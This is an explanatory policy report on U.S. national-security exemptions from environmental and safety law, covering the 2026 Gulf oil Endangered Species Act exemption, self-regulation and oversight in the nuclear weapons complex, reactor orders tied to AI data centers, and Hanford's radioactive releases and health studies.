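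The challengers' basic reply is that conditions in a law mean nothing if the president can satisfy them just by reciting them. They cite *Trump v. Cook*, a recent Supreme Court decision on the removal of officials, for the principle that the president may not make a decision "for any reason, or no reason", even when only the president can make it.

Precedent favors the government on questions of fact. For a century, the Supreme Court has refused to second-guess presidents' fact-finding under statutes that give them discretion. The challengers have a better chance on purely legal questions, such as whether "not available" can mean "too expensive", because judges routinely interpret statutes. The government would still argue that only a glaring misreading is enough.

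Judges have questioned security claims where more usual forms of review apply. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* described federal courts as unpersuaded by the administration's security reasons for halting offshore wind farms, and some judges suggested the government was not acting in good faith. In October 2026 a judge also rejected the administration's attempt to end a Clean Air Act suit against the AI company SpaceXAI, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026).

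### The Gulf exemption, step by step

The Endangered Species Act exemption began with a dispute over the Rice's whale. In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a biological opinion on the government's oil and gas program in the Gulf of Mexico, a formal analysis of whether the program threatened a species' survival. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) reports that the agency found the program likely to jeopardize the whale, mainly because ships would hit the animals. But the agency also identified an alternative that would avoid this, based on developing technology to prevent collisions, so drilling could legally continue. Environmental groups sued in Maryland because they thought the opinion understated the risks, while Louisiana and the oil industry sued in Louisiana because they thought it overstated them.

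On March 13, 2026, the Secretary of Defense sent the Secretary of the Interior a letter with the security finding. The Defense Secretary was concerned that a court might strike down the opinion, and with it the permission to harm some protected animals while drilling. According to the finding, such a ruling would disrupt production and endanger critical infrastructure, and some military bases get their fuel directly from Gulf refineries. Fine Day Radio's *Federal Judge Allows Tuesday Meeting on Gulf Oil Drilling Species Exemption* noted that the request came during a conflict with Iran, when fuel costs were rising.

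The Interior Department announced on March 16 that the Endangered Species Committee would meet. Two days later the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to block the meeting. The judge refused because the court probably had no jurisdiction and the announcement was probably not a final decision that anyone could challenge.

The committee met on March 31 by livestream. It had convened only three times before, always on an ordinary application, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*. Members generally thought they had no power to refuse, and they voted to exempt all the exploration, development and production described in the 2025 opinion.

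The committee concluded that it did not have to require measures against the harm, as it usually must, because nobody had filed an application. It added that the measures in the Secretary's finding would satisfy that duty in any case. The Marine Mammal Protection Act still protects the Rice's whale, and Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), writing for a law firm in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision*, warned offshore operators that they could still face lawsuits under that act.

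The exemption soon ended the earlier cases. On April 29 a federal judge in Louisiana withdrew an order requiring a new study of the whale, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After 'God Squad' Action* (2026) reported. On June 25 the judge in Maryland dismissed the environmental groups' case as moot in a ruling from the bench. If the act no longer covered drilling in the Gulf, a ruling on whether the agency had applied it properly would have no practical effect. The Secretary had named litigation over the 2025 opinion as the threat to national security, and the exemption ended it before the court could rule on the merits.

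### Oil supply and the threat of a lawsuit

The government's case for the exemption rests on energy supply in wartime. Committee members agreed with the Secretary and said that lawsuits under the act were already impairing oil development. The environmental law group Earthjustice replied in an April complaint that production was at record levels with the protections in place. It also objected that the finding concerned what a court might do in the future, not an existing conflict between whales and oil. The Center for Biological Diversity argued that the reasoning behind the finding "could be applied to any litigation", according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Asks Court to Reverse 'God Squad' Exemption for Gulf Oil* (2026).

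The same Maryland court's handling of the previous opinion supports the challengers. It struck down that opinion in August 2024 but delayed the effect of its ruling for several months because it recognized that a gap would harm the industry. The agency used the time to write the 2025 opinion. The government could fairly answer that a judge might be less patient the second time, and that a wrong guess is more dangerous during a war. Still, a court order with a similar delay would have dealt with the danger described in the Secretary's letter without an open-ended exemption.

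The legal arguments are mostly about procedure. The challengers say that the committee can act only after wildlife experts have found that a project would jeopardize a species and that no alternative exists, but the 2025 opinion identified an alternative. They also say that an exemption must concern a particular action, not a whole program of activities that companies have yet to propose. The government says that the Secretary's finding replaces the entire application process.

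The two sides also disagree about which court can hear the case. The committee says only the federal appeals courts for the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover the Gulf states, can review its decision, but the challengers sued in a trial court in Washington. NRDC's *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026) challenges the Secretary's finding as well as the committee's vote. Including the finding could matter because, if the committee had no choice, the finding was the only real decision and contains the only reasons a judge could review.

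More such cases may follow. According to NRDC, the president has directed the committee to meet every quarter.

### Where the cases stand

As far as is known, no court has ruled on whether any of the 2025 and 2026 exemptions is lawful. The table gives the latest reported status of each case.

| Case | What it challenges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (Washington, D.C.) | Clean Air Act proclamation | Both sides had asked for judgment by May 2026; undecided in August |
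| Coke ovens, taconite and sterilizers (three suits, Washington, D.C.) | Clean Air Act proclamations | Joined with the chemical case in March 2026 for shared legal questions; undecided in August |
| A fifth Clean Air Act suit (Washington, D.C.) | Clean Air Act exemptions | Undecided in August 2026 |
| Center for Biological Diversity (Washington, D.C.) | Gulf exemption and the security finding | Request to block the meeting failed in March 2026; complaint amended after the vote |
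| Coalition of environmental groups (Washington, D.C.) | Gulf exemption and the security finding | Filed April 2, 2026 |
| NRDC (Washington, D.C.) | Gulf exemption and the security finding | Complaint amended in spring 2026; NRDC lists the case as active |
| Environmental groups (Maryland) | 2025 biological opinion | Dismissed as moot, June 25, 2026 |
| Louisiana and oil industry groups (Louisiana) | 2025 biological opinion | Judge withdrew the order for a new study, April 29, 2026 |

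In July, Noe and colleagues described several suits against the Gulf exemption as pending. That may have changed. WORLD published *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) on November 20, and the four cases may include one or more of those suits. Other suits over the Gulf do not depend on the exemption. On November 17, for example, environmental groups sued over a drilling lease sale that the government held in August without an environmental review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026).

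Delay favors the government in the Clean Air Act cases. The coke-oven proclamation moved each deadline back by two years, to July 2027 for many of the standards. The Greater Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution's *Coke Ovens Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Consolidation and Abeyance* (2026) warned that the exemption could expire before a court decided whether it was legal. A short time limit is supposed to restrain the president, but it can also prevent courts from ruling on an exemption in time.

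### What the counts can show

The number of exemptions signed since 2025 is high but not extraordinary, but the number of plants and companies released from a rule far exceeds everything before. The two counts differ because exemptions vary widely in scope. Groom Lake accounts for more than a dozen presidential determinations, all about the secrecy of one base, while the Gulf exemption is a single order that covers an entire offshore industry.

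The waivers before 2025 covered the government's own sites and operations. Since then, most of the exempted plants have been private, and none of the six industries is part of the armed forces. The wording of the two clauses did not change in 2025, so the increase came from an administration that was willing to use them. It is hard to tell from one administration whether later presidents will do the same, but a ruling that courts cannot review the findings would make it easier for them.

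The rare use of waivers in the decades before 2025 could be a sign of restraint. A president who signs a waiver takes public responsibility for pollution, has to renew the waiver and may have to explain it to Congress. The Navy's return to ordinary permits in 2009 and the narrow wording of the Groom Lake exemption both fit this reading.

But officials often did not need a waiver, as at Vieques, and many of the rules never applied to combat equipment. At Groom Lake, the state secrets privilege ended a lawsuit that the waiver alone would not have stopped. The public record may also be incomplete, since waivers under the Toxic Substances Control Act can go unpublished.

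Lawsuits explain much of the pattern. Clinton exempted Groom Lake after a judge ordered EPA to publish its findings, Bush exempted the sonar exercises after a judge restricted them, and the Gulf finding was explicitly a response to litigation. In these cases officials used a formal waiver when a court was enforcing the ordinary rule or seemed about to. The number of waivers therefore depends partly on how many lawsuits succeed or look likely to, and it will be low wherever outsiders cannot sue. The 2025 air exemptions differ because the government invited companies to apply for them.

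## How the nuclear weapons complex came to regulate itself

The nuclear weapons complex rarely appears in the record of waivers, mainly because Congress never required its plants to have licenses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned the plants and the nuclear material and hired companies to run the plants. There was no private nuclear industry to license, so the commission set safety rules for its own contractors.

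Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to let private firms own reactors. Its opening declaration, reprinted in United States Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2014), calls defense the "paramount objective" and subordinates the general welfare to it. Commercial plants now needed a license from the commission, but sections 91 and 110 exempted defense production. Section 110 also exempted facilities that a contractor ran "under contract with and for the account of" the commission, a phrase that became important again in 2025.

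For the next 20 years the same commission promoted nuclear power, licensed it and made the material for bombs. In 1974 Congress moved licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to end this conflict of interest (American Nuclear Society, *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE*, 2025). The Department of Energy's list of the few government facilities that the 1974 act put under the NRC includes demonstration reactors that supply a utility and some stores for high-level radioactive waste, but no weapons plants. These plants went to a development agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, so the organization responsible for producing warheads still set its own safety rules.

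### Orders, indemnity and secrecy

The department governed its plants mainly through internal orders. An order generally binds a contractor only if it is part of the contract, and the department can change it without the public notice and comment normally required for a federal regulation. While a commercial reactor owner could be fined or lose its license for breaking an NRC rule, a weapons contractor that broke an order risked losing part of its fee. The official who set that fee also wanted the plant to meet its production targets.

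The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 reduced the contractors' financial risk by committing the government to pay the public's claims after a nuclear accident, even if the contractor had been grossly negligent. Few companies would have run the plants without this commitment, and it meant that injured neighbors could sue a defendant able to pay. But contractors also had less to lose from carelessness. In 2016, for example, two former operators of the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado settled a lawsuit by nearby landowners for $375 million, and the Department of Energy reimbursed them.

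Classification kept outsiders from finding out how well the arrangement worked. The 1946 act made information about weapons and the production of nuclear material secret from the moment anyone created it. Around 1990, the department was only just preparing to give an independent epidemiologist health data on some 200,000 nuclear workers, according to *Regulation of Nuclear Materials* (Schroeder, McMillan and Reicher, 1992), a panel discussion among a department lawyer, a South Carolina official and an NRDC lawyer.

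Schroeder, the department's own lawyer, told the panel that department sites were in "gross non-compliance" after eight to ten years of "environmental neglect in favor of production priorities". The admission is strong evidence because it went against the department's interest. But it does not show how much damage self-regulation did in earlier decades, when civilian industry also dumped waste under weak rules (RCRA was not enacted until 1976).

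### Oak Ridge and the hazardous-waste laws

The first big exception to self-regulation came from the waste laws, which Congress had written to apply to everyone. RCRA does not apply where it would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and the department argued that this exempted its weapons plants. It said that letting state inspectors onto the sites would conflict with the act's security requirements.

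The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and NRDC challenged this argument at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the state joined the suit on their side. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984) a federal judge ruled that the plant needed RCRA permits like any other site. The department did not appeal, but according to Reicher, the NRDC lawyer on the panel, it soon argued that RCRA did not cover "mixed waste", which contains both radioactive and ordinary hazardous material. Almost all the waste at a weapons plant has some radioactivity, so the ruling would have had very little effect under that reading.

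The department gave up that claim, but in 1986 it proposed classifying much of its mixed waste as nuclear "byproduct material", which RCRA exempts. NRDC and others sued, and 70 members of Congress objected. In May 1987 the department accepted that RCRA covered all its mixed waste. Since then EPA and the states have regulated the hazardous chemicals in mixed waste, and the department has regulated the radioactivity.

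The Justice Department also resisted enforcement, arguing that EPA could not issue orders to another federal agency because only the president could settle disputes within the executive branch. But EPA had issued 151 such orders to 13 agencies by April 1987, and Reicher said the Justice Department had not objected to any of them.

### A board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, explains that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made lawmakers doubt whether the Department of Energy could keep its plants safe without outside oversight. The Board has five seats for nuclear safety experts and about 110 staff who cover roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites.

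The Board can investigate and recommend, but it cannot make rules, issue fines or close a plant. It publishes its recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must answer them in writing but can refuse them. The Board reports unresolved problems to Congress. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the statute's description of the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the facilities.

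In 2019, for example, the Board recommended that the department do more to protect workers from accidents at its tritium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Tritium is a radioactive gas used in warheads. The department rejected the recommendation. The Board then required a yearly report on the plant's safety upgrades, which let it keep pressing the issue, but only while the department kept sending them.

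### Rocky Flats and the power to fine

On June 6, 1989, the FBI and EPA raided Rocky Flats, the Department of Energy plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads. It was extraordinary for federal agencies to search another agency's plant for evidence of crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offenses and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge the department or any individuals, although some grand jurors had wanted individuals charged.

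States could not prosecute the Department of Energy either, and they wanted to fine it. Ohio sued over pollution at the Fernald uranium plant near Cincinnati. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly waived sovereign immunity from fines for past violations under RCRA or the Clean Water Act. A court could still fine the department to make it obey an order. The reasoning resembled that in *Hancock v. Train*, the case about Kentucky's air permits.

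Congress reversed the RCRA part of the decision less than six months later with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal agencies for past violations and confirms EPA's power to issue orders to them. The act gave the department three years before it could be fined for storing mixed waste it had no means of treating, and required it to draw up treatment plans for state or EPA approval. Congress did not change the Clean Water Act, so the Court's ruling still protects agencies from fines for past water pollution.

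Schroeder had argued against fines before Congress passed the act. The department could not clean up every site at once, he said, so fines would take money from cleanup and become a "grant program to the states". The concern is reasonable, since an agency's managers don't pay its fines themselves. But a state that can impose fines has a better chance of getting a cleanup schedule the department will keep. If states lacked that power, the department could largely set its own priorities.

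The result was a patchwork in which the regulator depends on the hazard:

| Hazard at a weapons site | Who regulates it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Department of Energy, with advice from the Safety Board |
| Workers' radiation doses | Department of Energy |
| Radioactive discharges to water | Department of Energy, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Clean Water Act does not cover them |
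| Radioactive emissions to air | EPA and some states |
| Hazardous waste | EPA and the states |
| Mixed waste | EPA and the states for the chemicals, Department of Energy for the radioactivity |

When Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act in 1988, it let the Department of Energy fine contractors for breaking the department's nuclear safety regulations. The department then turned some of its orders into legally binding regulations, including limits on workers' radiation doses. But the department writes these regulations, decides whether to enforce them and can grant exemptions from them.

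### Why Congress never finished the job

The department considered giving up self-regulation in the 1990s. An advisory committee recommended in 1995 that outside agencies regulate nearly all safety at the department's nuclear sites, and in 1996 Secretary Hazel O'Leary backed a gradual transfer of nuclear safety to the NRC. The department and the NRC then tested the idea at a Berkeley laboratory, a chemical facility at Oak Ridge and a fuel storage pool at Savannah River. The NRC concluded that it could regulate such facilities without major changes to them, but the department concluded that the costs would outweigh the benefits, and Secretary Bill Richardson dropped the plan in 1999.

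The Safety Board also opposed external regulation of defense facilities. It and other opponents argued that licensing would be expensive, could delay weapons work and would duplicate existing oversight. The Board had an interest in the outcome, since a full regulator would have made it largely redundant. The cost argument had some force, because many buildings dated from the 1940s and 1950s and would have needed new safety analyses or expensive repairs. But they were hard to license partly because they had not been built to licensing standards, so an exemption like this becomes more expensive to end the longer it lasts.

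In 1997, the NRC took over safety regulation at two old uranium plants, in Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, after a government corporation had leased them to make fuel for commercial reactors. This suggests that age and secrecy did not make outside regulation impossible. However, the plants were no longer making material for weapons, so the NRC never had to decide whether to halt urgent military production.

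### Naval reactors

The Navy's nuclear propulsion program also regulates itself. It does not need NRC licenses, and Congress excluded it from the Safety Board's jurisdiction. Its safety record is very good. By its own account, it has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident that harmed the public. EPA surveys of harbors where the ships dock support that account with respect to public exposure.

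Military discipline alone can't explain this record. In January 1961 a small Army reactor in Idaho, also outside civilian licensing, exploded during maintenance and killed its three operators. Its design allowed one control rod, pulled out too far by hand, to start a runaway reaction.

The Navy's program differs from the weapons plants in who suffers when something goes wrong. A submarine's crew lives within yards of the reactor, and a serious accident could cost the Navy the ship and its access to foreign ports. At the weapons plants, the harm often reached workers and neighbors slowly and in secret, while a missed production target was obvious at once. The Navy's program is also organized differently. A single office, whose director serves for eight years, is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. The fleet operates the ships, but that office sets the reactor standards and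 examines the crews, so the people who need a ship at sea do not decide whether its reactor is safe. The office has also asked the NRC to review new designs, though it does not have to follow the advice.

The loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 people aboard, shows how the naval reactor program handled a rule that reduced military performance. The Navy's inquiry concluded that flooding had probably caused the reactor to shut down. The operating procedures protected the reactor but made it slow to restart, which may have left the submarine without the power to reach the surface. The program then changed the procedures so that crews could restore propulsion faster. A self-regulator with technical expertise can make such a trade-off quickly and sometimes well. But the Navy had a direct interest in both a safe reactor and a submarine that could surface, while the weapons plants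 had no comparable military reason to keep waste out of the groundwater.

### The Safety Board in 2026

The Board has not been fully staffed since before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). It lost its quorum of three in January 2025, and Patricia Lee has been its only member since October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum, the Board could offer only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. The Secretary could always reject the Board's recommendations but had to answer them in writing, which is not required for informal advice.

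In March 2026 two senior department officials, one of them Sosson, sent site managers a memo telling them to be more careful about what they gave the Board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the memo to a letter of protest in April. The memo describes the Board as an advisory agency that may review only the safety standards now in force and so has no right to see drafts. It also notes that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions. Under the memo, staff who think a request may exceed the Board's authority must withhold the information and refer the question to headquarters.

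The Board replied that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. It has the stronger argument about drafts. The department took the same position in 2018, and Congress then amended the law to provide for the Board's handling of "deliberative process information", which would make little sense if the Board could not see any. The dispute about weapons information is less clear-cut, because the Board does not oversee warhead design. But the law gives it any weapons information it needs for its other work, including overseeing the plants where workers dismantle warheads.

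In a July report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) lists eight requests that the department explicitly refused in the first half of the year, and calls its access problems the worst in its history. The department also stopped cooperating with a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. Stray current from a tester could reach a nuclear explosive. At the Nevada site where the department conducts underground experiments, the Board lost access to databases and received reports with passages blacked out. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the Nevada restrictions in late November.

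One refusal concerned two permanent exemptions at Pantex. An official of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that makes warheads, had exempted a storage area and a planned staging facility from rules that require a formal analysis of possible accidents and the controls against them. The Board asked for the technical reviews behind the decision, and the agency refused, saying they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The exemptions may be technically sound, but the Board could not check. Pantex would need the president's signature every year to be exempt from a hazardous-waste rule, whereas an official inside the agency that runs the plant could lift the nuclear safety rules permanently.

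The Board can still draw attention to problems. It told Congress about a June 2026 fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The fire was the fourth preventable one of its kind since 2023, and most of the building's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026).

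### Rewriting the department's rules

The department is trying to speed up weapons production by cutting its own rules. It was reviewing about 80 internal orders under Project Velocity, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026), and it released the first changes on August 13. Counts of those changes differ. *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), a notice from Berkeley Lab, a department laboratory, reports about 58 revised or canceled directives, 34 of them in the lab's contract. A November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counts 46 revisions and four cancellations.

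The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says that the changes remove duplication and keep "rigorous safety and security standards", and cites three decades of outside reviews that found the old directives too complex. The November letter came from Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund the department, who say the changes end standardized reporting of injuries and incidents. They also asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors drafted any of the new language.

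The loss of standard reports would make it harder to tell whether simplifying the directives had made plants less safe. Simplification need not do so, since a rule that nobody can follow gives no protection. The department also stopped using its established system for getting comments on drafts from the Board and the department's own safety experts. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) describes these events as a reversal of the reforms that followed the Cold War. Those reforms were easier to reverse because they relied so heavily on internal orders and on cooperation with an advisory board. The department cannot revise the states' powers over hazardous waste, which are set by statute.

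Radiation protection is also under review. The Board asked to see a memo from the Secretary titled "Approval to Eliminate ALARA". ALARA, or "as low as reasonably achievable", is the principle that operators must reduce radiation doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can. Around 1990, Schroeder had cited this principle to reassure the panel about self-regulation, saying it would keep the department's emissions well below EPA's standards.

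### The 2025 reactor orders and AI data centers

In May 2025 the president extended the department's role to reactors that private companies hope to sell. Executive Order 14301 (Federal Register, 2025) says that advanced reactors fall under the department rather than the NRC if the department has enough control over them and they do not produce commercial power. The order relies on section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act, the 1954 exclusion for contractors working for the government's account. *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (White House, 2025), a companion summary, argues that overregulation has stifled advanced reactors and that they could power data centers and chip factories.

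The 1974 act, however, gave the NRC authority over reactors that demonstrate a design's suitability for commercial use. The order says the new tests are meant only to establish whether the technology works. But the Department of Energy describes its pilot program as a route for "advanced reactor demonstration to fast-track commercial licensing", which sounds much closer to what Congress assigned to the NRC. The program chose companies such as Oklo, Aalo Atomics and Last Energy, and aimed to have at least three designs sustaining a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. In August 2025, Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee objected that the department appeared to be encroaching on the NRC's licensing duties.

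A second order from the same day, *Executive Order 14299* (2025), deals with AI directly. It tells the Department of Energy to use its legal authority to approve privately funded reactors at its sites, including reactors that power AI data centers. It also starts a process for designating some data centers at or linked to those sites as "critical defense facilities". The order requires the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028, and sets a 30-month target for one at a Department of Energy site.

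That designation does not by itself exempt a reactor from NRC licensing, because the Atomic Energy Act determines which reactors need a license. But the order may let a company that sells AI services to the public power them with a reactor the NRC has not licensed, if the data center is in the right place and the department has enough control over the reactor. The government could defend this by arguing that the same data centers may do defense work. The 1954 exclusion was written for plants that made bombs for a single customer, and it is much harder to apply to a dual-use business.

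The difference between civilian and defense rules may also shrink because the civilian rules are changing. Under another May 2025 order, the NRC is revising 47 regulations, and in July 2026 it proposed removing its own ALARA requirements, according to a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). If the NRC and the department both drop the principle, commercial and weapons workers will both have lost that protection, and the weapons plants will not need an exemption from ALARA.

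## What was released at Hanford and what it costs to clean up

Hanford, in southeastern Washington State, was part of the self-regulated nuclear weapons complex. It made 67 metric tons of plutonium between 1944 and 1990, nearly two-thirds of the government's supply, according to *A Short History of Hanford Waste Generation, Storage, and Release* (Gephart, 2003), a report from a Department of Energy laboratory. Scientists have since reconstructed much of what escaped, so the harm is easier to estimate at Hanford than at most secret plants.

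### How plutonium production made waste

Workers put slugs of uranium metal into a reactor, where neutrons turned a small part of the uranium into plutonium. They kept the spent fuel under water while its most intense radioactivity faded, then dissolved it and separated out the plutonium with chemicals. A ton of fuel yielded about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium. Processing that ton in the early plants also produced about 8,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid, which went into underground tanks. Later processes cut this to 1,300 gallons or less.

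Dissolving the fuel also sent radioactive gases up the stacks. Eight of the nine reactors took cooling water from the Columbia River, ran it through the core once and returned it. The plants pumped weaker liquid waste into ponds, trenches and, for a time, wells. The estimates in the table are Gephart's, except for the lower Green Run figure, which comes from the National Park Service.

| Release | Amount | When |
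|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 to the air | 739,000 curies | Mostly 1944–1947 |
| Iodine-131 from the Green Run | 8,000–11,000 curies | December 1949 |
| Radioactivity in reactor water returned to the river | 110 million curies | 1944–1971, highest in 1956–1965 |
| All liquids discharged to the ground | 400–450 billion gallons | Over about 50 years |
| Tank waste deliberately drained into the ground | 120–130 million gallons | 1946–1958 |
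| Suspected and confirmed tank leaks | 1–1.5 million gallons | First suspected in 1956 |

A large release in curies, a unit of radioactivity, does not always mean a large dose. Nearly two-thirds of the radioactivity in the river came from manganese-56, half of which decays every 2.6 hours. In the peak years, a typical nearby resident received an extra 1 to 5 millirem a year from the river, compared with about 300 from natural sources. People who ate a lot of local fish received 50 to 130 millirem, and some Native Americans may have received ten times as much.

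### Iodine-131 and the Green Run

Iodine-131 caused most of the public's radiation dose from Hanford's releases to the air. It collects in the thyroid gland, and children took it in mainly by drinking milk from cows that grazed on contaminated grass. Estimates of the dose to a child's thyroid at the most exposed location are uncertain, ranging from 54 to 870 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) over a few years.

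Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the amount released depended heavily on how long the fuel had cooled before processing. Engineers originally thought 60 to 65 days was enough. When pressure for plutonium grew, the plants sometimes processed fuel after 30 to 60 days, and in 1945 perhaps after less than three weeks. Fuel cooled for 30 days contains about 13 times as much iodine-131 as fuel cooled for 60. Most of the iodine escaped before the two original plants had filters on their stacks. By the late 1950s the fuel cooled for more than 200 days on average, which left almost no iodine-131 to release.

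The Green Run was a deliberate release. The Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and US officials wanted to use the gases from its plants to estimate how much plutonium it was making. They suspected that the Soviets were processing "green" fuel, which had barely cooled. In December 1949, Hanford therefore dissolved a ton of fuel only 16 days after taking it out of the reactor, bypassed the filters and tracked the gases across the countryside. According to the National Park Service, the wind kept changing and the scientists lost track of the release.

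The service also compares the Green Run with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which released about 15 curies. Some people near Three Mile Island were evacuated, but nobody told Hanford's neighbors about the Green Run. The Green Run contributed only 1% to 1.5% of Hanford's total iodine-131, and routine production did far more damage than the experiment.

### The ground and the tanks

Most of the 400 billion gallons or more that Hanford discharged to the ground was cooling water and other liquid with little or no contamination. But the large volume of water pushed contamination already in the soil deeper and faster. By the early 2000s, polluted groundwater lay under about 150 square miles, and parts of it exceeded drinking-water standards.

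The tanks are more dangerous because they hold the strongest waste. Hanford's operators built 149 tanks with a single steel shell between 1943 and 1964 and expected them to last 20 years. They began adding 28 double-shell tanks in 1968. The plants generated about 525 million gallons of tank waste, but evaporation, treatment and discharge to the ground reduced this by 90%. Between 1946 and 1958, operators drained at least 120 million gallons into the soil to make room for new waste. That is about 80 times the highest estimate of what the tanks have leaked, though operators had first removed some of the radioactivity from part of the drained waste.

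The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Hanford overview* estimates that about 56 million gallons of waste remain and that at least 67 tanks have probably leaked, including three that are leaking now. The department's *Hanford's Tanks* (2025) lists 57 leaking tanks, past and present. Both counts are partly judgments, because engineers infer old leaks from falling liquid levels and contaminated soil. Current leaks are slow. GAO reported that tank T-111 had been losing about 640 gallons a year since around 2010. A double-shell tank leaked from its inner wall in 2012, and the Department of Energy has since emptied it and taken it out of service.

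### How scientists estimated the doses

In 1986 the Department of Energy published documents describing specific releases of radioactive material from Hanford, and public alarm led it to order the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project. According to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*, the project had to establish how much material escaped, how it reached people and what doses they might have received. The department gave the scientific work to its contractor-run laboratory at Hanford. A separate technical panel supervised the work, partly because few neighbors would have trusted the department to investigate itself.

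Nobody had measured most of the early stack releases directly. *Iodine-131 releases from the Hanford Site, 1944–1947* reconstructed them from the plant's operating records, following each batch of fuel from the reactor to the dissolving tank. From the fuel's history, the scientists calculated how much iodine it contained on the day workers dissolved it. They then ran a computer model many times with different plausible values to estimate hourly releases and their uncertainty. Other models traced the iodine through the air to grass and milk.

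The *Summary and Conclusions* of the National Academies' review of the project's documents questioned how the scientists had tested the environmental model when so few monitoring data existed for 1944 to 1949, the years when most of the iodine escaped. It also found little discussion of quality control. The estimate of the total release is fairly secure because it is based on production records, but the dose to any one child is much less certain.

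### The thyroid study

The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study tested whether the iodine had made people ill. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle sampled people born between 1940 and 1946 to mothers living in seven counties of eastern Washington. These people were infants or small children when the releases were highest. The Health Physics Society's *Society News Archive* gives the final number of participants as 3,440.

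The researchers examined the participants for thyroid disease, estimated each person's dose, and checked whether disease was more common at higher doses. This design avoids comparing Hanford's neighbors with people elsewhere, who might differ in diet or medical care. The researchers found that neither thyroid cancer nor any of the other thyroid disorders they studied was more common at higher doses. They published the final results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 2004.

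The *HTDS Guide* from CDC, which sponsored the study, says the findings do not prove that the radiation had no effect. It concludes that any added risk is probably too small to observe with the best methods available.

Critics doubted that the study had enough statistical power to detect a real effect. Participants' doses depended on where they had lived and how much milk they had drunk some 50 years earlier, which people often misremember. Assigning many people the wrong dose makes a real relationship between dose and disease harder to detect. Thyroid cancer is also rare, so a sample of 3,440 contains few cases. A National Academies committee that reviewed the draft in 1999 thought the study was well designed, but found that its investigators had overestimated its power and overstated how definitive the results were.

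Radioactive iodine can cause thyroid cancer in children, as it did after Chernobyl. The study suggests that Hanford did not cause a large increase in thyroid disease across the seven counties, but Hanford could still have caused some individual cancers. The study also did not cover exposure from the river, where the highest doses probably went to a few people who ate a lot of fish.

### Workers and their claims

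Workers often received higher doses than people living nearby, and had better records of their exposure. The International Nuclear Workers Study covered about 310,000 workers in the United States, Britain and France, including people at Hanford. In 2023 it found that the death rate from solid cancers rose by about half for each gray (100 rad) of exposure. The average worker received about a fiftieth of a gray, so the average increase was about 1%, though it was much larger for the most exposed.

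In 2000 Congress created a compensation program for nuclear weapons workers. A worker with a qualifying cancer can receive $150,000 and medical care if radiation at work was at least as likely as not to have caused it. Where records are too poor to estimate doses, the government can pay whole groups of workers without proof that radiation caused each person's cancer. The program therefore pays some people whose cancers had other causes, so the number of awards does not measure how many people Hanford harmed.

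Chemicals are harder to assess. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) describes Lonnie Rouse, who spent nearly 20 years at Hanford packaging plutonium and monitoring waste. The tanks exposed him to at least 48 potentially hazardous chemicals, and medical experts attributed his neurological disease to chemicals at work. The Department of Energy has appealed his state claim more than 20 times.

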